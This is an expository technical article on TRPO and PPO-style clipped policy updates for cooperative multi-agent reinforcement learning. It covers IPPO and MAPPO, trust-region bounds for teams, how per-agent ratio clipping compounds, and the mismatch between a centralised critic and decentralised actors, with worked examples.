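# Clipped and trust-region policy updates for teams of agents that train together and act separately

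## Cooperative teams, shared training and the clipped policy update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes those probabilities step by step. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time and share a single reward, as a group of warehouse robots might share one score for every delivery. A large change to a policy can make it perform much worse, so two widely used methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limit the size of each change. John Schulman and colleagues designed both for a single agent. Training a team is more complicated because each agent's update also changes the conditions its teammates face.

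### The team problem

The usual formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists its parts: N agents; a set of states; a set of actions for each agent; transition probabilities, which depend on the state and the joint action (all the agents' actions together); one reward function for the team; a set of observations for each agent, and their probabilities; and a horizon or a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step $t$, the agents act simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives a single reward $R_t$. The goal is a high expected return, $J = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$.

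No agent observes the state itself, so it helps an agent to remember what it has observed and done so far. That record is its local history $h_i$, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends on nothing else. The joint policy is the product of the separate ones:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The product form prevents two agents from both going left half the time and both going right the other half, unless their histories contain a shared signal for which way to go. This restriction makes finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon NEXP-complete, so it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the fully observable single-agent problem takes polynomial time. As of 2024, Amato knew of no method that learns a globally optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP without a model of the environment.

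Experiments on these methods often use two benchmarks. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit of a combat team in the video game StarCraft II and observes only what is near that unit. Amato nonetheless describes SMAC as nearly fully observable, so good results there are weak evidence about tasks with much hidden information. Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides a simulated robot among several agents, each controlling one or more joints. The agents share a reward for the movement of the whole body, so a leg that pushes at the wrong moment lowers the reward for all of them.

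### Training together, acting apart

Agents that must act separately can still train together, for instance in a simulator that exposes the full state. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Amato notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term. He uses it for any training that involves information or coordination the agents lack when they act.

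In the methods covered here, each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and the team has a centralised critic. The critic estimates value using information that the individual agents lack, and the agents act without it once training ends. It estimates how well the current separate policies do together, so its estimates don't directly measure what a single central controller could achieve.

The critic supplies the advantage. Write $V(s)$ for the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ for the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage is the difference:

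$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An advantage of +2 means that the action brings 2 more units of return than the policy's average in that state, so learning should make the action more likely. In a team, a is the joint action, and every agent receives the same joint advantage regardless of what its own action contributed.

A critic that takes only the true state as input is unsound under partial observability. Amato illustrates this with a problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. The critic has only two values, one for each position of the tiger. It gives no credit for listening, because listening doesn't change where the tiger is, so agents trained with it learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that takes both the joint history and the state avoids this bias.

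Many implementations also use parameter sharing, in which one network serves as the policy of every agent. Learning is faster because every agent's experience trains the same weights, but sharing can severely limit the reward the team can earn. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) construct a one-state game for an even number of agents, each with actions 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all N agents choose 1 with the same probability p, the expected reward is $2p^{N/2}(1-p)^{N/2}$, which has a maximum of $2/2^N$ at p = ½. That is one half for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. This limit applies only when the shared network gives every agent identical probabilities.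 Adding the agent's index to the network's input lets one network play both roles.

### From the true return to TRPO's bound

The single-agent theory starts with the question of how an agent can tell, from experience collected under an old policy π, whether a new policy $\tilde\pi$ would do better.

The advantage under the old policy equals the expected value of $R_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. Now let the new policy generate a trajectory, and add up these discounted advantages along it. Each $\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the $-V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ of the following step, and what remains is the discounted rewards minus $V_\pi(s_0)$. In expectation the rewards come to $J(\tilde\pi)$ and the starting value to $J(\pi)$. This gives the performance-difference identity, which goes back to Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002:

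$$J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s) \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)$ is the discounted expected number of visits to state s under the new policy. The identity is exact, but that term makes it awkward to use, because the data show which states the old policy visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore keep the old state distribution and maximise a surrogate objective:

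$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same gradient, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. Whether a step is small enough depends on how far the new policy is from the old one, which the theory measures in two ways.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities of the old policy $\pi$ and the new policy $\tilde\pi$, $D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi(a \mid s)|$. It measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones, weighted by the old policy, $D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}$. If a policy with two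 equally likely actions shifts to 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.020.

Let α be the largest total variation in any state, and ξ the largest absolute advantage. Schulman and colleagues prove that

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

One of their two proofs shows why α is squared. Suppose both policies draw their actions with the same random seed, arranged so that they agree with probability at least 1−α at each step. They pass through the same states until they first disagree. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of the first disagreement, so its error comes only from the second one onward, and the probability of two disagreements is of order α².

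Because $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, the bound still holds when the largest KL divergence replaces α², which makes the penalty $C \cdot D_{KL}^{\max}$, with $C = 4\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses the sharper Pinsker inequality, $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}/2$, which would halve C here. The bound implies monotonic improvement. If the new policy equals the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$, so any policy that maximises the right-hand side has a true return of at least $J(\pi)$.

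The guarantee is very cautious. With γ = 0.99, moving a fraction α of the probability can raise the surrogate by at most 200αξ, while the penalty in its total-variation form is 39,600α²ξ. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α stays below about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability in every state. Schulman and colleagues so replaced the penalty with a constraint. TRPO maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence at or below δ, the size of the trust region. Using the average departs further from the guarantee, but a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. Each update needs an approximate second-order calculation, then a line search that shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the constraint holds. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance.

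### PPO's clip and its four cases

PPO aims at the same stability with ordinary gradient steps. It works with the probability ratio

$$r = \frac{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

for each action in the data. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, then r = 1.5. Weighting by r makes data from the old policy stand in for the new policy's choices, and up to constants the surrogate becomes the average of rA. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replace that average with

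$$L^{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function leaves r alone inside the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε and returns the nearer endpoint outside it. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it the two terms are equal and the clip has no effect. Outside it there are four cases, shown here for advantages of +1 and −1:

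| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, a good action has already become much more likely. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the sample contributes no gradient. The gradient is also zero in the last row, where a bad action has already become much less likely. In the two middle rows, a good action has lost probability or a bad one has gained it. The minimum is then the unclipped term, and the sample keeps its full gradient, which moves the policy back towards the old one. A sample therefore loses its gradient only when the ratio is above the interval and the advantage is positive, or below the interval and the advantage is negative. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust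 Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for an agent's own ratio $r_i$ in a team.

Without the minimum, the clip would also flatten the objective in the two middle rows and leave bad moves uncorrected. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it performed extremely badly.

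The clip is also closer to TRPO's original penalty than it looks. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the clipped gradient exactly. The coefficient is zero except in the first and last rows of the table, where it takes the value that cancels that sample's gradient.

### Repeated passes over one batch

At the start of each round, the new policy is a copy of the old one, so every ratio equals 1. This is inside the clipping interval, so the clipped and unclipped gradients are the same at the first step. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) uses this fact in its analysis. If an implementation takes only one gradient step per batch before collecting new data, the value of ε has no effect.

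PPO, however, reuses each batch for several epochs, each a full pass over the batch in small portions, and the ratios drift away from 1 from the second gradient step on. Schulman and colleagues compared surrogates with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, which was negative because of one task, a running half-cheetah. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, and the best of several KL penalties averaged 0.74.

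### An approximate trust region

For small changes, the clip range ε can be converted into a trust-region size δ. Expanding the logarithm around r = 1 gives $D_{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(r-1)^2]$, so ratios at the edge of the clip interval correspond to δ ≈ ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on trust regions for language models, gives the same conversion.

The clip only removes an incentive, one sample at a time, so the ratios often leave the interval. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with ε = 0.2, where the nominal ceiling is 1.2. All samples depend on the same network weights, so an update driven by one sample also shifts the probabilities of others, and a clipped sample contributes no gradient to counter the shift. In a count over a million samples, the condition for pushing a clipped ratio further out held in 25 to 45 per cent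 of cases, depending on the task. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios between about 0.007 and 4.5 on a simulated four-legged robot, with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate that decayed to zero. The range widened with more epochs.

Keeping the ratio inside the interval does not bound the KL divergence, because the clip acts only on the sampled action. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent sampled the first. A new policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001 leaves that action's ratio at exactly 1, yet the KL divergence is about 1.5, and it grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. Total variation is easier to bound. It could not exceed ε if the ratios of all actions in all states lay between 1−ε and 1+ε, but the measurements above show that real training runs do not meet that condition.

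Modern implementations often supplement the clip by ending the epochs early once the KL divergence grows too large, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes. Sun and colleagues dropped the clip altogether. Their method maximises the plain surrogate and stops when the average of |r − 1| passes a threshold, and it outperformed PPO across many continuous-control tasks. This result can be reconciled with the score of −0.39, since that run had no clip, no penalty and no stopping rule of this kind. Some limit on the reuse of old data appears to be necessary, and the clip imposes one with little computation, though imperfectly.

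Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* that the single-agent analysis applies directly to a team if the joint policy replaces π. The ratio r then becomes the joint ratio, the product of all N agents' own ratios. The best-known team versions of PPO instead clip each agent's ratio $r_i$ separately. Each agent then learns in an environment that changes as its teammates update, whereas TRPO's proof assumes a fixed environment.

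## Clipping each agent's own ratio

The most direct way to apply PPO to a team is to give every agent the single-agent objective and have each one limit only the change in its own policy. Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) both do this. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) presented IPPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, and Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested both algorithms on four benchmarks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Both algorithms perform well, although neither inherits TRPO's guarantee.

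### One objective, two critics

IPPO and MAPPO maximise the same expression, the average of the agents' separate clipped objectives:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\big]$$

Both also add a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Agent i's term contains only its own ratio, so a large change in agent 2's policy does not affect when agent 1's clip applies.

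The algorithms differ in the critic behind $A_i$. Both compute the advantage by generalised advantage estimation, which starts from the error in the critic's estimate at each step:

$$e_{i,t} = R_t + \gamma V_i(t+1) - V_i(t), \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e_{i,t+l}$$

The error is positive when a step went better than the critic estimated. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors fade from the sum. IPPO used λ = 0.95, and its $V_i$ depends only on the agent's own recent observations. In MAPPO, the critic also receives global information. Yu and colleagues got better results on hard maps by combining the global state with agent i's own observation, so the estimates differ somewhat between agents.

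In most of these experiments the agents share one actor network and one critic network. IPPO therefore involves some centralised training too, but only through the shared weights.

### Early evidence on how tight the clip should be

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate could replace clipping in IPPO, since it also shrinks policy changes and might stabilise training equally well. Without clipping, IPPO performed poorly on all six SMAC maps (battle scenarios) they studied, and lowering the learning rate did not recover the lost performance. They suggested that clipping reduces some of the harm from non-stationarity by suppressing the most destructive updates.

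The test shows that the two are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that non-stationarity is the reason, since clipping also helps a single agent in a fixed environment. The published settings also make it hard to see how the clip could be so important on the hard map 6h_vs_8z. IPPO made one pass over each batch there, which works out to two gradient steps, and the clip can have an effect only at the second.

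Yu and colleagues found that settings common for single agents were too aggressive for MAPPO. In continuous control, practitioners commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 minibatches and train on it for tens of epochs. Even ten epochs of 32 minibatches make 320 gradient steps on the same data. For teams, they recommend at most 10 epochs on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones, preferably without splitting the batch, so that each epoch is one step. On SMAC, 15 epochs consistently led to a suboptimal policy, with especially poor results on the hard maps MMM2 and corridor, while 5 or 10 epochs worked well. A single minibatch performed best on 22 of 23 maps. With four minibatches, MAPPO failed to solve any of the selected maps.

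The clip range ε showed a similar pattern. With ε = 0.05, agents learned more slowly on several maps but reached consistently high win rates, with less variation between runs. With ε at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, final win rates were often lower. Yu and colleagues advise keeping ε below 0.2, the usual single-agent value.

They again attribute this to non-stationarity, because fewer epochs and a tighter clip limit how much each agent's environment changes per round. This is plausible, but other causes could contribute. Splitting a batch also makes each gradient noisier, and the experiments used the same ε to clip the critic's updates, so the results for ε combine its effects on the policy and the critic.

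### MAPPO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

MAPPO remains a standard baseline. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MAPPO and IPPO as the state of the art on the original SMAC among on-policy policy-gradient methods, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. It rebuilds rival methods inside the MAPPO framework for a fair comparison. *MARPO* (2025) includes MAPPO among its strong baselines on SMAC-Hard, a version of SMAC whose opponents switch randomly between scripted strategies. In *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, MAPPO and IPPO both do well in most scenarios. IPPO also still serves as a starting point for new methods, as in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a study of how agents generalise in teams with different kinds of members.

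Papers on newer methods do report improvements. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that a clipped method that updates agents one by one gives more stable results than MAPPO. The people proposing a new method usually make such comparisons themselves, and much of the evidence comes from SMAC and a few similar games. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with top results on SMAC and a football benchmark may do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks.

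### Why TRPO's guarantee does not carry over

TRPO's proof assumes a fixed environment. In IPPO and MAPPO, each agent learns separately, so its environment includes its teammates, whose policies change during training.

Suppose two robots can move a heavy box only if both push at the same time. Each pushes with probability 0.5, so in robot 1's data its push works half the time. The next update raises robot 1's probability of pushing to 0.6 and robot 2's to 0.8. Robot 1's push now works 80 per cent of the time, but robot 1's ratio doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the change from 0.5 to 0.6.

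The unexpected change helps in this case. But if noisy data had led robot 2 to lower its probability to 0.3, the chance that the box moves would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.18, even though robot 1's update was an improvement given robot 2's old policy.

TRPO's argument fails for a separate learner because the surrogate leaves out changes in the transition probabilities. It measures an update by the change in action probabilities, multiplied by transition probabilities that are assumed to stay the same. Researchers have no single agreed way to measure this non-stationarity. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* that earlier work used several indicators, and they propose an explicit measure.

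### A bound that adds up every agent's change

In their 2023 analysis, Sun and colleagues reason that centralised training can control the teammates' updates too, so it can also limit the shift they cause. Their first step is to split the shift into parts. For two agents,

$$\tilde\pi_1\tilde\pi_2 - \pi_1\pi_2 = (\tilde\pi_1 - \pi_1)\,\pi_2 + \tilde\pi_1\,(\tilde\pi_2 - \pi_2)$$

For agent 1, the first part is endogenous, meaning it comes from the agent's own update, and the second part is exogenous, meaning it comes from the teammate's update. In the box example with the new probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, the chance that the box moves rises by 0.23. For robot 1, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of that rise is endogenous and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 is exogenous. With N agents, replacing the old policies with the new ones one at a time gives N changes that add up to the total. This one-by-one replacement happens only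 in the proof, and the agents still update simultaneously.

Their theorem turns this into a lower bound. Let $\alpha_{\text{team}}$ be the sum, over all N agents, of the average total variation between the agent's old and new policy. Let ξ be the largest absolute advantage, as before. Then for every agent i,

$$J(\tilde\pi_i) - J(\pi_i) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_{\text{team}}\right], \qquad U_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_j - 1)\,A_j\big]$$

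Here $J(\pi_i)$ is the expected return measured by a value function over agent i's local states, and $A_j$ is the advantage at the point in the proof where the agents before j already have their new policies. The bound for one agent therefore contains every agent's surrogate and divergence. Like IPPO and MAPPO, it uses a separate ratio for each agent, and its penalty grows with the policy changes of the whole team.

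Sun and colleagues conclude that separate ratios can still guarantee monotonic improvement, but their theorem supports this much more weakly than TRPO's does for a single agent. The average of $|r_j - 1|$ is twice the total variation, so the surrogates can add up to at most $2\xi\alpha_{\text{team}}$. With γ = 0.99, the penalty inside the brackets is $198N\xi\alpha_{\text{team}}$, which is 99N times as large. The right-hand side is therefore negative for every update, however small, and is zero only if no agent's policy changes. It can be positive only when γ is below 1/(N+1), or one sixth for five agents. Small enough steps can make TRPO's bound positive because its penalty is proportional to the square of the policy change, but here the penalty is proportional to the change itself.

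The weakness comes from one loose step in the proof, which bounds a factor by ξ even though that factor shrinks as the policies change less. Keeping the smaller value would restore a squared penalty. The theorem also assumes that the agents' local states together make up the full state, and it evaluates each teammate's policy at agent i's local state, which makes most sense when all agents share one network. Computing the exact advantages would require data from half-updated teams, which exist only in the proof. Sun and colleagues use the ordinary batch instead and acknowledge that this introduces bias.

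The practical rule they derive has firmer support. Keeping each agent's divergence at or below δ/N, where δ now limits total variation, is enough to keep the team's total divergence at or below δ. A shorter argument for this rule is that the total variation between two joint policies never exceeds the sum of the agents' own total variations. If the δ/N limit holds in every state, the joint policy stays within δ, and TRPO's original bound applies to the team with the joint ratio in the surrogate.

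As in the single-agent case, an agent's total variation stays at or below ε if all its ratios stay within the clip interval. Splitting a total of δ = 0.5 equally allows ε = 0.1 for each of 5 agents, or about 0.019 for each of 27. An equal split is the simplest option, but Sun and colleagues leave open how best to divide the total.

### How separate clips compound

Larger teams need a smaller ε because the joint ratio is the product of the agents' ratios, and small changes in each can multiply into a large change for the team. The table gives the range of the joint ratio when every agent's ratio stays between 0.9 and 1.1, followed by the highest ratio each agent could have if the joint ratio had to stay at or below 1.1.

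| Agents | Lowest joint ratio | Highest joint ratio | Highest equal $r_i$ for a joint ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 1.019 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 1.010 |
| 27 | 0.06 | 13.1 | 1.004 |

With 27 agents, a joint action can become 13.1 times as likely even when every agent's ratio stays within its interval. The last column is close to 1 + 0.1/N, which agrees with the δ/N rule.

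These are extreme cases, because all agents must reach the same edge of the interval on the same sample. If each of 27 agents were at 0.9 or 1.1 at random, many of the changes would cancel, and the joint ratio would mostly lie between about 0.5 and 1.5. But the agents share a reward, so their advantages for a joint action tend to have the same sign. After a successful joint action, each agent's update tends to make its own part of that action more likely, which pushes the ratios in the same direction.

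### What happened on StarCraft maps

Sun and colleagues checked the argument on SMAC, starting with the five-agent map 2s3z. They recorded the highest and lowest ratios as the number of epochs grew. Ratios left the clipping interval: they could exceed 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3. More epochs widened the range, and a smaller ε slowed the widening. Single-agent PPO is already known to behave this way. Because individual ratios can leave the interval, the joint ratios in the table are not strict upper limits either.

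The clip nevertheless reduced the divergence greatly. In a first round of 100 epochs with ε = 0.1, every measured average total variation was below 0.2, which is twice the theoretical limit that would hold if no ratio escaped the clip. Without a clip, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. When Sun and colleagues kept ε at 0.1 and compared maps of different sizes, the divergence summed over all agents grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. The number of epochs had less effect on this sum in the first round.

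They then trained IPPO with recurrent networks, which can remember earlier observations, and compared returns at different clip ranges. On all four maps, ε = 0.1 gave the best returns. With 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon levelled off at a poor solution, especially on 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m, which have 10 and 27 agents. Sun and colleagues recommend even smaller values for these two maps, such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. But on maps with 5 and 8 agents, ε = 0.01 was too tight, and each update was too small to improve the policy effectively.

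The results support a smaller ε for larger teams, but they don't show that ε should shrink exactly as 1/N. Under that rule, the best value for 27 agents would be a little over a third of the value for 10, but the recommended range is the same for the maps with 10 and 27 agents. The maps also differ in difficulty. In a later test, Sun and colleagues adjusted ε by rule of thumb, using 0.1 for teams of about 8 to 10 agents and 0.05 on bane_vs_bane, a map with 24. They also tried clipping the joint ratio, which did better than clipping each agent's ratio separately at the same ε.

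### Whether IPPO and MAPPO have the same objective

In that later test, IPPO and MAPPO scored nearly the same on four maps. Sun and colleagues infer that how the critic is trained may matter less than enforcing the trust region. Their theoretical reason is that the two objectives are equivalent once the critics have converged.

The argument relies on two lemmas from *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). A centralised critic that takes every agent's history and action as input converges to the true expected return for each combination. A local critic converges to the average of those returns over everything its agent cannot see. Averaging the centralised advantage over the hidden information should therefore give the local advantage.

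For an ordinary policy gradient this is enough, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the two kinds of critic give the same gradient in expectation. PPO's objective is different because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently, and it acts on each sample before any averaging. A small example shows the effect. An agent cannot tell whether it is in state X or state Y, which are equally likely, and it chooses between two equally likely actions:

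| | State X | State Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of action a | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Return of action b | 11 | −3 | 4 |
| Centralised critic's value | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Local critic's value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantage of a, centralised critic | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Advantage of a, local critic | +4 | −2 | +1 |

Both critics are exact given what they see, and both give action a an average advantage of +1. While the ratio for a is inside the clip interval, the average gradients are also equal. If the ratio reaches 1.5 with ε = 0.2, only samples with a negative advantage keep their gradient. The average gradient with respect to the ratio is then −0.5 with the centralised critic and −1 with the local one. The clip also removes the gradient from different samples, those from state Y with the centralised critic and those from state X with the local one. The two clipped objectives therefore coincide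 only while no ratio has left the interval, as at the start of each round, or when the critics give every sample the same advantage.

Convergence is also a strong assumption, and Lyu and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic. The policies change after every batch, so the critics are always estimating the value of a team that has just changed. Their proof also requires critics that use the agents' histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that under partial observability, a critic given only the state can add unbounded bias to the policy gradient, so the two gradients can differ even on average. MAPPO's usual critic is less prone to this problem because it has a recurrent network and receives the agent's own observations along with the state.

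The critic's inputs can matter a lot. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did far better than an early version of MAPPO on some hard maps, with a median win rate of 80 per cent against 0 on corridor. A year later, Yu and colleagues measured 98.4 per cent for IPPO and 100 per cent for MAPPO on the same map. The critic's inputs may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Yu and colleagues found that SMAC's own global state leaves out details such as which actions an agent has available, and that a critic given only this state did worse on the harder maps.

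Even with good inputs, IPPO and MAPPO don't always perform equally well. Yu and colleagues report similar results for the two on most SMAC maps, but on 27m_vs_30m IPPO won 69.5 per cent of games and MAPPO 93.8. The difference also grew with team size in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89 with two players, but 20.75 and 23.04 with five. MAPPO's critic received the hidden cards as input, which probably made it easier to learn accurate values as the number of players grew. More information doesn't always help, though, and in *TABX* IPPO did better than MAPPO in three of the battle scenarios.

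## The mismatch between a shared critic and separate actors

A centralised critic can be perfectly accurate and still lead separate agents to learn the wrong actions. It scores the joint action, but each agent controls only its own part, so an agent that acts well gets a bad score whenever a teammate acts badly. This can happen even in a very small game. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) named the problem the centralised-decentralised mismatch in *DOP*.

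### A game in which both agents drop the best action

Two agents each choose A or B once and share the reward:

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 8 | −12 |
| Agent plays B | −12 | 6 |

Suppose two agents receive a reward of 8 if both play A, 6 if both play B, and −12 if their actions differ. The best joint action is for both to play A. If each agent currently plays A with probability 0.4, the average return is 0.16 × 8 + 0.48 × (−12) + 0.36 × 6 = −2.32, and the joint advantage is the reward minus this average. When agent 1 plays A, the joint advantage is +10.32 if agent 2 also plays A and −9.68 if agent 2 plays B. Because agent 2 plays B more often, agent 1's average advantage is −1.68 for A and +1.12 for B. The same is true for agent 2, so both agents learn to play A less.

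Each update toward B strengthens the next. When both agents play A with a probability of 0.4, B returns 2.8 more than A on average. Once that probability has dropped to 0.3, the difference is 6.6. The agents end up always playing B, for a reward of 6 instead of the 8 they would get if both played A. A is the better choice only if the teammate plays it with a probability above 9/19, or about 0.47, so the outcome depends on the agents' starting probabilities.

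A guarantee of monotonic improvement doesn't help here. If both agents raise their probability of A together, the average return falls to −2.53 before climbing to 8. Every gradual path from the starting point to the best joint action passes through a return at least that low, so a method whose small updates never lower the return ends at B.

### The variance and the feedback loop

Wang and colleagues describe the mismatch through the variance of agent i's policy gradient. Write $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the teammates' actions. For a given joint history and a given action of agent i,

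$$\text{Var}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \text{Var}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\big]\;\nabla\log\pi_i\,(\nabla\log\pi_i)^{\mathsf T}$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_i$ depends only on the agent's own policy, so it factors out, and all the remaining variance comes from the teammates. In the two-agent game, A returns 8 or −12, so its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 20² = 96 and its standard deviation is 9.8, almost six times the size of the average advantage of −1.68. An agent needs about 34 samples of A to bring the standard error down to the size of that average.

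The other part of their account is a feedback loop. An agent may become less likely to take its part in the best joint action if that part has a negative value when averaged over its teammates' behaviour. The agent's worse policy then lowers the joint values from which its teammates learn, which makes their policies worse too.

Comparing the average values of actions is a better test for the mismatch than checking their sign. Adding 20 to every reward in the game would raise A's average from −4 to 16 and B's to 18.8, so B would still win. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses such a comparison. In its version, the mismatch arises when an agent's share of the best joint action has a lower average value than some other action because the teammates are exploring or still play badly.

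The mismatch therefore causes two problems. Noise can hide which action is better on average, though more data reduces this noise. The average can also be higher for the wrong action, as it is in this game, and no amount of data corrects that.

### Problems that resemble the mismatch

The mismatch arises even without non-stationarity, though a teammate that is learning makes it worse. If agent 2 never learned and kept playing A with probability 0.4, agent 1 would still average −1.68 when it played A.

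The mismatch can also arise when the critic sees no more of the state than the actors do, as in the two-agent game, which has only one state and nothing to observe. The bias in the tiger problem is separate because it comes from hidden information.

Lag between value learning and policy change doesn't affect the figures above either, since they assume exact values. Lag tends to affect local critics more than centralised ones. Lyu and colleagues (2021) describe a centralised critic's values as more stable when policies change. In the game, the joint values 8, −12 and 6 stay correct whatever the agents do. The local value of A falls from −4 to −6 when the teammate's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and a local critic has to relearn it.

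### Bias and variance in centralised and local critics

A centralised critic contains the information that both agents should play A, but it may not be able to guide them there. Lyu and colleagues tested this in their 2024 analysis using the Climb Game, in which two agents have three actions each. The team earns 11 if both choose the first action, loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earns 5 if both choose the safer third action. With uniformly random policies, agent 1's three actions return about −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7 on average.

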